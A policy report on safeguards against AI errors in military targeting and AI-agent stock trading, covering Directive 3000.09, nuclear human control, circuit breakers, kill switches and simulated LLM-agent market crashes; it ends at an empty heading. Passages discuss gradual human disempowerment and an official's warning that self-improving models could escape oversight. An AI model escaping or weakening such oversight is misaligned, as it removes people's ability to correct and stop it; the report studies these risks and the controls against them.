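An army that lets AI choose its targets for 20 years will lose most of the people who know how to choose them. Officers retire, and nobody trains replacements for work that the system does. If the army then discovers a serious flaw in the system, it may keep the system running because switching it off would leave the job undone.

Replacing one AI model with another is easier than going back to working without AI. The Pentagon's decision to authorise more AI vendors reduces its dependence on any single company, but does not preserve the skills people would need to do without AI altogether.

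Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that this kind of dependence could spread through the economy, culture and government until people had permanently lost their influence over all three. People can control institutions directly, by voting or by taking their money elsewhere, but institutions also serve people because they need people's help. A government that relies on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing. If AI did the work and the fighting, the government would no longer have that reason, and people would have only their votes and spending to protect them.

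Competition would make it hard to avoid handing more work to AI, just as it makes human review hard to keep. People who lost influence in one area would also be weaker in the others, because citizens whom the economy no longer needs have less power to bargain with their government. This could happen even if no AI sought power. Each decision to hand over a little more work might look sensible, even if everyone would reject the final result.

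A forum post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that even if wages vanished, people would still own the companies, land and machines and receive the income from them. Governments could also tax whatever the AIs earned. The post argues that the more likely danger is a small group of people ending up with nearly all the power, and that even this group probably wouldn't lose control unless its AI systems had misspecified objectives. Otherwise, the leaders of a few countries and companies could ask a truthful AI adviser where things were heading and agree to stop. The post also argues that handing decisions to a trustworthy AI could be good for people, who are often selfish and incompetent.

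Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that scenarios like this one include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who are losing their jobs and influence would organise, vote and perhaps riot, so the trend could split or reverse. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious disruption before the technology arrives.

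According to the forum post, a slow problem also gives people time to understand it and respond. But dependence on AI can grow a lot in the time a response takes. The number of Robinhood accounts for AI agents roughly doubled between early July and late September 2026. If that number kept doubling every three months while a regulator spent two years writing a rule, it would grow 256-fold, to more accounts than Robinhood has customers. Growth would slow before then, but the market might already rely on agents by the time the rule was written.

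Kulveit and colleagues identify a plausible way for dependence on AI to become permanent. Their conclusion that all of humanity could lose control this way is much more speculative, and the objection about ownership is serious. The narrower claim that an army or a bank could become unable to work without a flawed system rests on far fewer assumptions.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving wild land and building on it. Building is permanent, while preserved land can still be built on later. They showed that if people will learn more about the land's value over time, comparing only the average benefits and costs leads to too much building. The comparison leaves out the value of being able to decide later, which economists call option value.

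Suppose an army is considering dismissing its human targeting staff. There is an 80% chance that its AI system is sound, in which case dismissing them saves $100 million. There is a 20% chance that the system has a hidden flaw, which would cost $300 million because the army couldn't rebuild the staff in time. Dismissing them now gains $20 million on average (80 − 60), so it looks worthwhile.

Now suppose the army can keep the staff for another year, at a cost of $10 million, and use the time for tests that would reveal any flaw. It then dismisses the staff only if the system is sound, and the average gain is $70 million (80 − 10). Waiting is worth an extra $50 million. If the army could instantly rehire its staff, it would not have this reason to wait.

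Waiting also has no value if nobody learns anything. In this example, the tests need to catch more than one flaw in six to justify the extra year. That may be difficult when the flaw appears only in a major war, and a quiet year will seem reassuring whether or not the flaw exists. Knight had ten months to learn from its loss in October 2011. It fixed the system that had failed, but the SEC found that it didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

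A president can't undo a nuclear strike launched on a false alarm, so waiting can be very valuable. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, notes that US policy allows a president to "ride out" an attack and retaliate later, because enough weapons would survive to strike back. An official critique from the Carter years, published by the National Security Archive (2019), accepted that a president could decide within minutes but said that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

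Waiting is risky here too, because if the alarm is real, missiles in silos may be destroyed before they can be used. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* argues that the option to launch early deters an attack, because an enemy can't count on destroying those missiles. It also argues that a false alarm is improbable, since a real attack would probably come at a time of rising tension. The deterrence argument has some force, but the second argument is weak because the Soviet false alarm of 1983 came at a time of rising tension, which gave officers more reason to believe it.

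Delay is a serious error when waiting causes permanent harm, as it can for an air-defence crew under attack. An army that spends a year testing software meant to find schools on its target lists may, during that year, hit a school that the software would have found.

Caution sometimes means intervening. When Knight's router began sending orders that nobody could explain, the cautious choice was to disconnect it at once. Knight would have lost some business that morning, but it could have switched the router back on later.

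## Safeguards proposed for military use

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so most military safeguards try to stop an error before anyone acts on it. In the United States, the most detailed rules cover weapons that select their own targets. Fewer rules cover software that only advises people, even though Maven, one such system, reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target.

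### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive is meant to make weapons less likely to attack unintended targets. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the causes of such attacks listed in the directive include human error, coding errors, poor communications and enemy cyberattacks.

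The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets a person has selected.

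That phrase doesn't require a human in the loop. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who knows that a valley contains missile launchers and no civilians could release drones to hunt the launchers for an hour without anyone having to approve each attack. Releasing the same drones over a city would presumably involve too little human judgment, but the directive sets no clear test.

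The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that, contrary to some news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) the same. But in June 2026 a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require this, so even if the official describes current practice accurately, the military could change it without breaking the rule.

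The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. They can waive this review for an "urgent military need". According to Breaking Defense, it was doubtful in 2023 whether any weapon had been through the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a dangerous system.

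It can also be hard to say which weapons are autonomous. If an operator selects a column of vehicles and a drone decides which one to hit, it is debatable which of them selected the target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

A bigger gap is that the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it seems not to cover decision-support systems such as Maven. The laws of war and other Pentagon rules still apply to the strikes these systems recommend. A commander must approve those strikes, but automation bias can weaken that check.

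### The rewrite and the Senate's bill

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. Commanders remain personally accountable under the new policy (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The deadline for the update passed in early September, but no revised directive appears to be public as of early December.

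Frequent revision makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be out of date within six months. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, feared that haste would weaken testing and human judgment. In a letter to Hegseth, he asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks (Gallego, 2026). His office published questions that included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had considered that enemies might deliberately provoke accidents. The United States could lose its bases in an allied country if an accident happened there.

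In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that the Pentagon's January memo had "apparently" removed the human-judgment rule. Months later, Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still described the rule as part of the directive, but noted that it has never had a clear definition.

A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the human-judgment rule into law, according to Liang. It would also require that operators have a way to intervene or shut a system down, and enough data to supervise it. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a log of failures and near misses. The committee based much of its version on text from Senator Coons's office (2026), which would require staff to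 "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons in use.

A log of near misses could be especially useful. If every command had been required to read one, commands might have learned of the missing link between the Minab analyst's notes and the target database before anyone was killed, provided somebody had recognised the problem as a near miss.

The committee's bill supports autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would become law. Horowitz told NOTUS that he is not very worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but that it would be useful for Congress to put the human role into law. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon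 memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the command had received its first deadlines.

### Testing and the people who do it

Testing is the main safeguard against a system that works well in a demonstration and fails in the field. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon's testing habits come from an earlier kind of AI, which did one task and stayed the same after certification. Generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so a single certification is soon of little use. They cite a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now out of date, but the wide range supports the argument that a test on one task is a poor guide to performance on another.

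In August, Kane and Chaudhry warned that the Pentagon lacked the capacity to evaluate the AI it was adopting. Two months later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published findings that supported their warning.

The GAO's report of 14 October found that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staffing shortage and give the council a formal charter.

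Empty posts don't prove that any particular system is unsafe, because the armed services and other offices also run tests. But the Pentagon is leaving fewer people to find faults in its models as it adopts more of them. Its 2027 budget request would cut the budget of its independent testing office by two thirds, according to Liang, although the Senate bill would give that office the job of checking that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team before the Minab strike.

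In the defence act for 2026, Congress required a standard way to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses, and a committee of senior officials to set policy on the risks of advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A standard assessment would let one military service reuse another's results, but very rare errors would still be hard to test for.

### Limits on place, time and task

An army can also limit where and how long a weapon may act, so that the situation has less time to change after a commander has judged it safe. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or request instructions. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding limits for all states, and would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to places without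 civilians.

Suppose a drone hunts missile launchers and would mistake a certain kind of bus for one. In each square kilometre of the area, such a bus appears on average once every 1,000 hours. A drone that searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour has about a 0.5% chance of meeting one. If it searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours, the chance is 63%.

A shorter search also finds fewer launchers. If launchers and buses are spread evenly, the limits reduce hits on both by the same proportion, and an army that needs to destroy 20 launchers will send more drones and hit as many buses as it would have without the limits. Limits reduce civilian deaths per launcher destroyed only if commanders use them to choose places and times with few buses.

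None of this would have helped at Minab, where missiles flew to coordinates that people had already approved. Limits on the questions an army asks its AI are more relevant to such cases. CSET recommends using AI for narrow questions that suit it, leaving the interpretation of an adversary's intent to people, and considering a complete ban on AI in some areas. Payne's wargames support the advice about intent, because the models there misread one another at decisive moments. But this advice would be hard to enforce, because an officer who is allowed to ask an AI whether launchers have left their shelters will be tempted to ask why they left.

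### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that supply models can also restrict their military use. Anthropic, which signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The ban on autonomous warfare is partly a safeguard against error, because Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own.

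The Pentagon believed it should be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, without extra restrictions from Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). In late February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites the court's opinion. Anthropic refused.

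On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth wrote that the military would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). He allowed six months to switch to another supplier. The campaign against Iran began on 28 February, with Claude still in use.

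Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found one of the designations unlawful. The Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after making that designation, and she thought this was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A week later, the Pentagon said the company was still a designated risk, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

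On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). The majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026)). The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had not given it the notice and chance to respond that the law requires (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case,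 because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight a war. But a company may know better than its customer when its product is unfit for a job, and punishing a company for admitting this may discourage others from doing the same. Limits set by suppliers are also a weak safeguard. The Pentagon had seven other AI vendors on its most secret networks by May, and Anthropic's terms did not rule out decision support, such as Claude's work on the Iran target list.

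### Human control of nuclear weapons

Pledges to keep nuclear weapons under human control address the danger that a machine could start a nuclear war by itself. The United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan have made such a pledge in some form, according to Jensen and colleagues. Israel and North Korea have not. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, without specifying that a machine would order it.

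In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such joint statement by the United States and China. It is not binding, does not define control and provides no way to verify compliance. A 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France is broader because it also covers actions critical to informing a decision on nuclear use. An AI system that assesses whether an attack is under way seems to fall under that pledge but not under the Lima statement.

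In late 2025, more than 110 states in the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The two countries with the most nuclear weapons thus support human control in their own statements but resist having other states elaborate on it. The Senate committee's bill would forbid the US military to use AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It doesn't include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets.

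Separate warning channels reduce the risk that a false alarm will mislead the people in control. The United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and ground radar, before concluding that missiles are on the way. Using the same AI to interpret both would weaken this protection. If each channel raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and the alarms are independent, both will raise one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If instead one false alarm in 20 comes from a fault in AI software that the channels share, both will raise one on the same day about once in 54 years. A state could avoid this by keeping one channel free of AI, or by using systems with different designs and training data, though different models can still share errors.

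### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The draft text would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war and regulate the rest. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the negotiators' mandate ran up to a review conference in November. As of early December, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

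Most governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons, or at least want to keep talking about one. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject and three, including Russia, voted against. More than 150 supported another in 2025, but the United States switched from supporting to opposing. Supporters could write a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as states did for landmines and cluster bombs. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. If they stayed out of this one too, it would not cover the countries whose errors could do the most damage.

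### Hotlines and advance notice

Even a state with good safeguards may make a mistake, and its rival may take it for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. In the imaginary crisis over the strait, notice of Northland's exercise could have prevented the first misreading.

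Hotlines don't help if one side refuses to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A state may also be unable to explain why its AI failed or to promise that it won't fail again, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They want rivals to agree, before deploying autonomous weapons, on how they would communicate about such failures.

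Horowitz and Scharre have proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on a 1972 agreement that set rules for American and Soviet warships operating near each other. Two navies with robot boats could then agree, for instance, that neither would treat a radar lock as an attack, while each kept the rest of its software secret. CSET also suggests restraint in attacking a rival's AI systems, since commanders who find that an enemy has tampered with their side's systems may no longer trust any warning from them.

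### Rivals who cheat, and the cost of delay

An agreement may leave a state worse off if its rival secretly breaks it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret bioweapons programme. The convention still has no formal verification system. Fujimoto and Benz expect agreements on military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible, changes quickly and also has civilian uses.

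A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can do the same for software. Whether a robot boat waits for a person's approval may depend only on a setting, which its owner could change an hour after the inspectors leave. Researchers can examine a neural network's internal workings, but their methods do not yet give evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

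Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, conclude that AI researchers must help lead arms control. They want researchers to develop tamper-resistant ways to check a rival's system and to study whether limits on computing power would reduce the risks. They suspect that computing power is more closely linked to danger in military AI than in AI generally, but they have not tested this. Such limits would not stop systems like the robot boats, which could start a battle with two simple rules and almost no computing power. Militaries also use commercial models such as Claude, so counting only the computing power in military projects would miss much of the relevant computing power. Any ban on building superhuman AI would be similarly hard to verify.

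They acknowledge that governments now seem unwilling to be more open about military AI, and that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They also mention the argument that arms control can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. They reply that the risks are too serious to wait for better relations, and that states which can't yet agree on limits should proceed cautiously and keep talking.

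Many safeguards, such as accurate target data and a second warning channel, protect a state from its own errors even if its rival lacks them. Fujimoto and Benz add that a state may want its enemy to keep people in control, because an enemy that launches by mistake endangers everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to share some methods of preventing accidents, as well as to demand promises from each other.

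The objection that human approval takes too long is harder to answer. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior officials have said the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. If missiles will hit a ship in 40 seconds, the crew could die waiting a minute for approval. Directive 3000.09 allows for this by exempting some defensive systems from senior review if people supervise them.

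The argument for acting quickly is much weaker for fixed targets such as buildings, and for nuclear retaliation if enough of a country's weapons would survive a first strike. Mobile launchers are harder, because one may escape and fire during a two-hour check. An army could reserve its quickest procedures for them, but every commander with an urgent target would have a reason to ask to use those procedures too.

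## Safeguards proposed for trading

A stock exchange can stop all trading at once, a protection that armies lack. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 1987, and regulators have since added checks on individual firms and shares. These controls apply to orders from AI agents as well as orders from people. But most of them react to one firm's error or a sudden move in price, so they may act late, or not at all, when many agents make the same small mistake.

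### Checks on each order

Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check every order automatically before it reaches an exchange. The software must block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a set credit or capital limit, orders whose price or size looks wrong, and apparent duplicates. The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, are more detailed. For example, a trading system must switch itself off after a strategy has repeated a set number of times, and stay off until a member of staff turns it back on.

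These checks suit errors like Knight Capital's. The SEC's rule already applied to Knight in 2012. The firm paid a $12 million penalty, the first under the rule, for failing to enforce its limits.

The checks do much less when many agents err together, because each order looks normal. In the market that Wang and Saxena simulated, each agent held 300 shares worth $100 each and could sell them all in a single $30,000 order, which no sensible size limit would block. If all 400 agents sell, the orders add up to $12 million. When one seller sold that many shares over ten minutes in a market without agents, the price fell by 2.6%. When the agents reacted to a fake headline, nearly all their orders arrived within four minutes and the price fell by about 9.6%.

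Credit limits don't help either, because customers who sell shares they already own take on no debt. A broker that handled all 400 accounts could add up the orders and slow them down, but the SEC's rule doesn't require brokers to look for customers who are all making the same mistake.

### Kill switches and loss limits

The EU's rules also require each trading firm to have a kill switch that can cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The switch can't reverse completed trades, and how quickly it works depends on how soon somebody decides to use it. Many firms may not have one for their AI. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures. That figure covers banks' AI in general, so it doesn't show how many trading systems lack a switch.

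If many firms use their kill switches at once, the market loses buyers as well as sellers, as it did when dealers' systems shut down in the crash of May 2010. Switching off an AI that is selling by mistake helps the market, but prices fall further if firms also switch off the AIs that are buying.

A firm can also set a limit on losses, but the effect depends on what happens when the limit is reached. Wang and Saxena stopped each agent from trading once it had lost 3%, which kept the agents from deepening an existing crash. They then tried a stop-loss, a common order that sells the holding when the price falls to a set level. With stop-losses at the same 3%, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because each round of sales set off the next.

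### Price bands for single shares

US exchanges limit the prices at which orders can trade through a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which regulators introduced after the 2010 crash. Each share can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side. This would prevent trades at a cent like those of 2010. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes.

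A steadier fall can stay within the band because the average price falls too. Suppose a share drops from $100 to $91 at an even pace over five minutes. Its average price over that time is $95.50, so the lower edge of the band is $90.73 and trading continues. If the same fall had taken one minute, the average would still have been about $99, and the band would have stopped the fall at around $94.

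This happened in Wang and Saxena's simulation, where the fake headline triggered no pauses in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The table shows the average price drop with 400 agents that traded as DeepSeek's model did. The outside crash began with a large sale by another trader.

| Control | Fake headline | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| US price band and pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
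| Agents stop trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents' orders freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents act only on confirmed news | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |

The freeze worked best overall. If the price fell unusually far within a minute, a simple program blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes, without waiting for an LLM to respond. Other investors could keep trading, and they bought the cheap shares. However, at the setting in the table, false alarms stopped DeepSeek's agents 0.6 times in a calm hour and Gemini's 2.4 times, or about 4 and 16 times in a full trading day. A looser setting cut the false alarms to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour and still gave good protection.

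Requiring a second source for news stops a false headline from having any effect, but only if the second source is independent. When half of the 400 agents treated the false headline as confirmed, 88% of runs still ended in a crash.

### Halting the whole market

US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They do so again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply after 3:25 pm. Today's rule would have stopped trading in May 2010, when the index was down by more than 8% at its lowest. Trading continued because the thresholds in force at the time started at 10% and used the Dow Jones index.

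A market-wide halt is the existing control best suited to correlated errors, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing which firm or model is at fault. But it does nothing about errors in only a few shares. If a company that makes up 5% of the index loses half its value, the index falls by 2.5%. The market can also fall a long way slowly without triggering a halt. Three days of 6% losses would cut its value by about 17%.

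### Whether halts calm markets

China tried market-wide halts for four days in January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day, the index fell 5%, then reached 7% six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached 7% only a minute or two after trading resumed, and the whole trading day lasted less than half an hour, including the halt. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

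Many observers blamed the selling in China on the "magnet effect", in which investors who fear being locked in sell before a halt and so bring it closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, models a market with a halt and finds that prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold. But investors in China had other reasons to sell, because the currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Shares also kept falling for most of January after China dropped the halts.

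The American halts of March 2020 went better than China's, with no similar rush to the next threshold. As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index never reached the 13% threshold, and closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days. A working group set up by the exchanges later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without it.

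The gap between thresholds probably explains part of the difference. Chinese investors had only two percentage points left before the market closed for the day, so anyone who needed cash had to sell at once. American investors had six points left before the next halt, which would last only 15 minutes.

Pausing trading in individual securities can also disrupt the pricing of funds that hold baskets of shares. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them on such funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other. They couldn't do this reliably while some of the funds or shares were paused, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

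More capable agents might strengthen the magnet effect. A system that can predict a halt at a 7% fall has a reason to sell at 5%, and it should predict that other systems will do the same. A halt is most useful when it gives someone time to find out what is wrong. Fifteen minutes may be enough for a company to deny a false story and for agents to read the denial. But if the agents share a flaw in how they interpret prices, they will probably place the same orders when trading resumes, unless people switch them off during the halt.

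### Breeden's proposals

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need a new kind of circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether the goals of AI trading agents could include the aims of public policy. The Bank is exploring both ideas but has not proposed a rule on either. Breeden also called human approval of every action "unlikely to be realistic" and said that more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability may be needed.

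Stopping only the faulty models would do less harm than halting all trading, but regulators would need to know which orders came from which model. EU firms already have to record which algorithm made a trading decision, and regulators could ask them to also record which AI model it used. Even then, regulators may not be able to tell within minutes which model is at fault. If a third of traders used that model, switching it off would also remove a third of the possible buyers.

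A public aim could change how a system trades for the fund whose quick sale of bonds would cost it $3 million and lower the value of other investors' bonds by $294 million. If selling early would save the fund $6 million, a system that counts only the fund's profit would sell, for a net gain of $3 million. If its goal also counted 2% of the other investors' losses, or about $5.9 million, the cost would rise to $8.9 million, more than the $6 million saved, and the system would look for a slower way to sell.

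The percentage is hard to choose. If the goal counted all of the other investors' losses, the fund could hardly ever sell a bond that it rightly expected to fall, and the bond would stay overpriced. If only one fund adopted such a goal, it would also lose money to rivals that sold first, so regulators would have to require the goal of everyone. They would then have to check the goals that systems learn in training, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

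### Simulation, testing and a wider kill switch

In June, the Bank launched a project with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's central bank, hoping to learn more about herding from simulated markets. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) compares the choices of LLM portfolio managers with those of managers that follow simple rules. Researchers will study how the agents interpret information and respond to limits, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The comparison should show whether LLMs herd more than the rule-based managers do. It is less suited to studying crashes that take minutes, because portfolio managers mostly decide what to hold over longer periods.

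On 30 September Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). He was concerned about more than trading, and warned that models which improve themselves could escape meaningful oversight (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). He wanted rigorous tests before and after deployment to ensure that "intervention is both possible and effective", and thought formal regulation was the wrong place to start.

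A switch that turns off a whole model would disrupt much more than one that cancels a firm's orders. Banks may use the same model to answer customers, detect fraud and write software, and all of that would stop too. Firms would need a replacement ready, or the authorities might hesitate to use the switch when it was needed.

Recent incidents give some support to Bailey's worry about control. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says they have further illustrated how hard it is to align and control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". Its summary links this difficulty to cyber-attacks and disruption of firms' operations, but gives no example of a market crash.

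International rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 June the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. The board can't impose rules on its members, so any effect on trading agents will depend on whether and how national regulators adopt the practices.

### Pressure from legislators

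In January the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee said that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were taking a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reported in April that the Bank disagreed, and that Breeden had pointed in a letter to its scenario analysis and planned tests of herding. On 1 April the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said that firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole system, but that this could change rapidly.

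The Bank is clearly studying the problem, but studying it doesn't stop a mistaken trading order. The committee also criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under a regime for critical suppliers by the end of 2026. Regulating these companies could matter more than running another simulation, because a fault at one AI company could affect many banks at once.

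In the United States, Foster and Sherman (2026) led eight House Democrats in writing to the chair of the SEC on 23 June about brokers that let AI agents trade for their customers. Their 13 questions covered herding and correlated decisions, according to Wang and Saxena. The lawmakers also asked whether existing securities laws are enough or Congress needs to act, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by 13 August, two weeks after the lawmakers' deadline.

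The lawmakers wanted to know what legal responsibilities brokers, AI developers and even "AI agents themselves" have, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026). An agent has no money to pay a fine, so in practice somebody else would have to be responsible. If the law lets brokers and developers blame each other, neither has much reason to pay for better controls. Senator Mark Warner had already urged the US Treasury to help develop rules, arguing that unclear rules also hold back innovation, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Ahead of Hearing with Secretary Bessent, Warner Encourages Treasury to Better Understand* (2026).

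### Cutting agents off from payments

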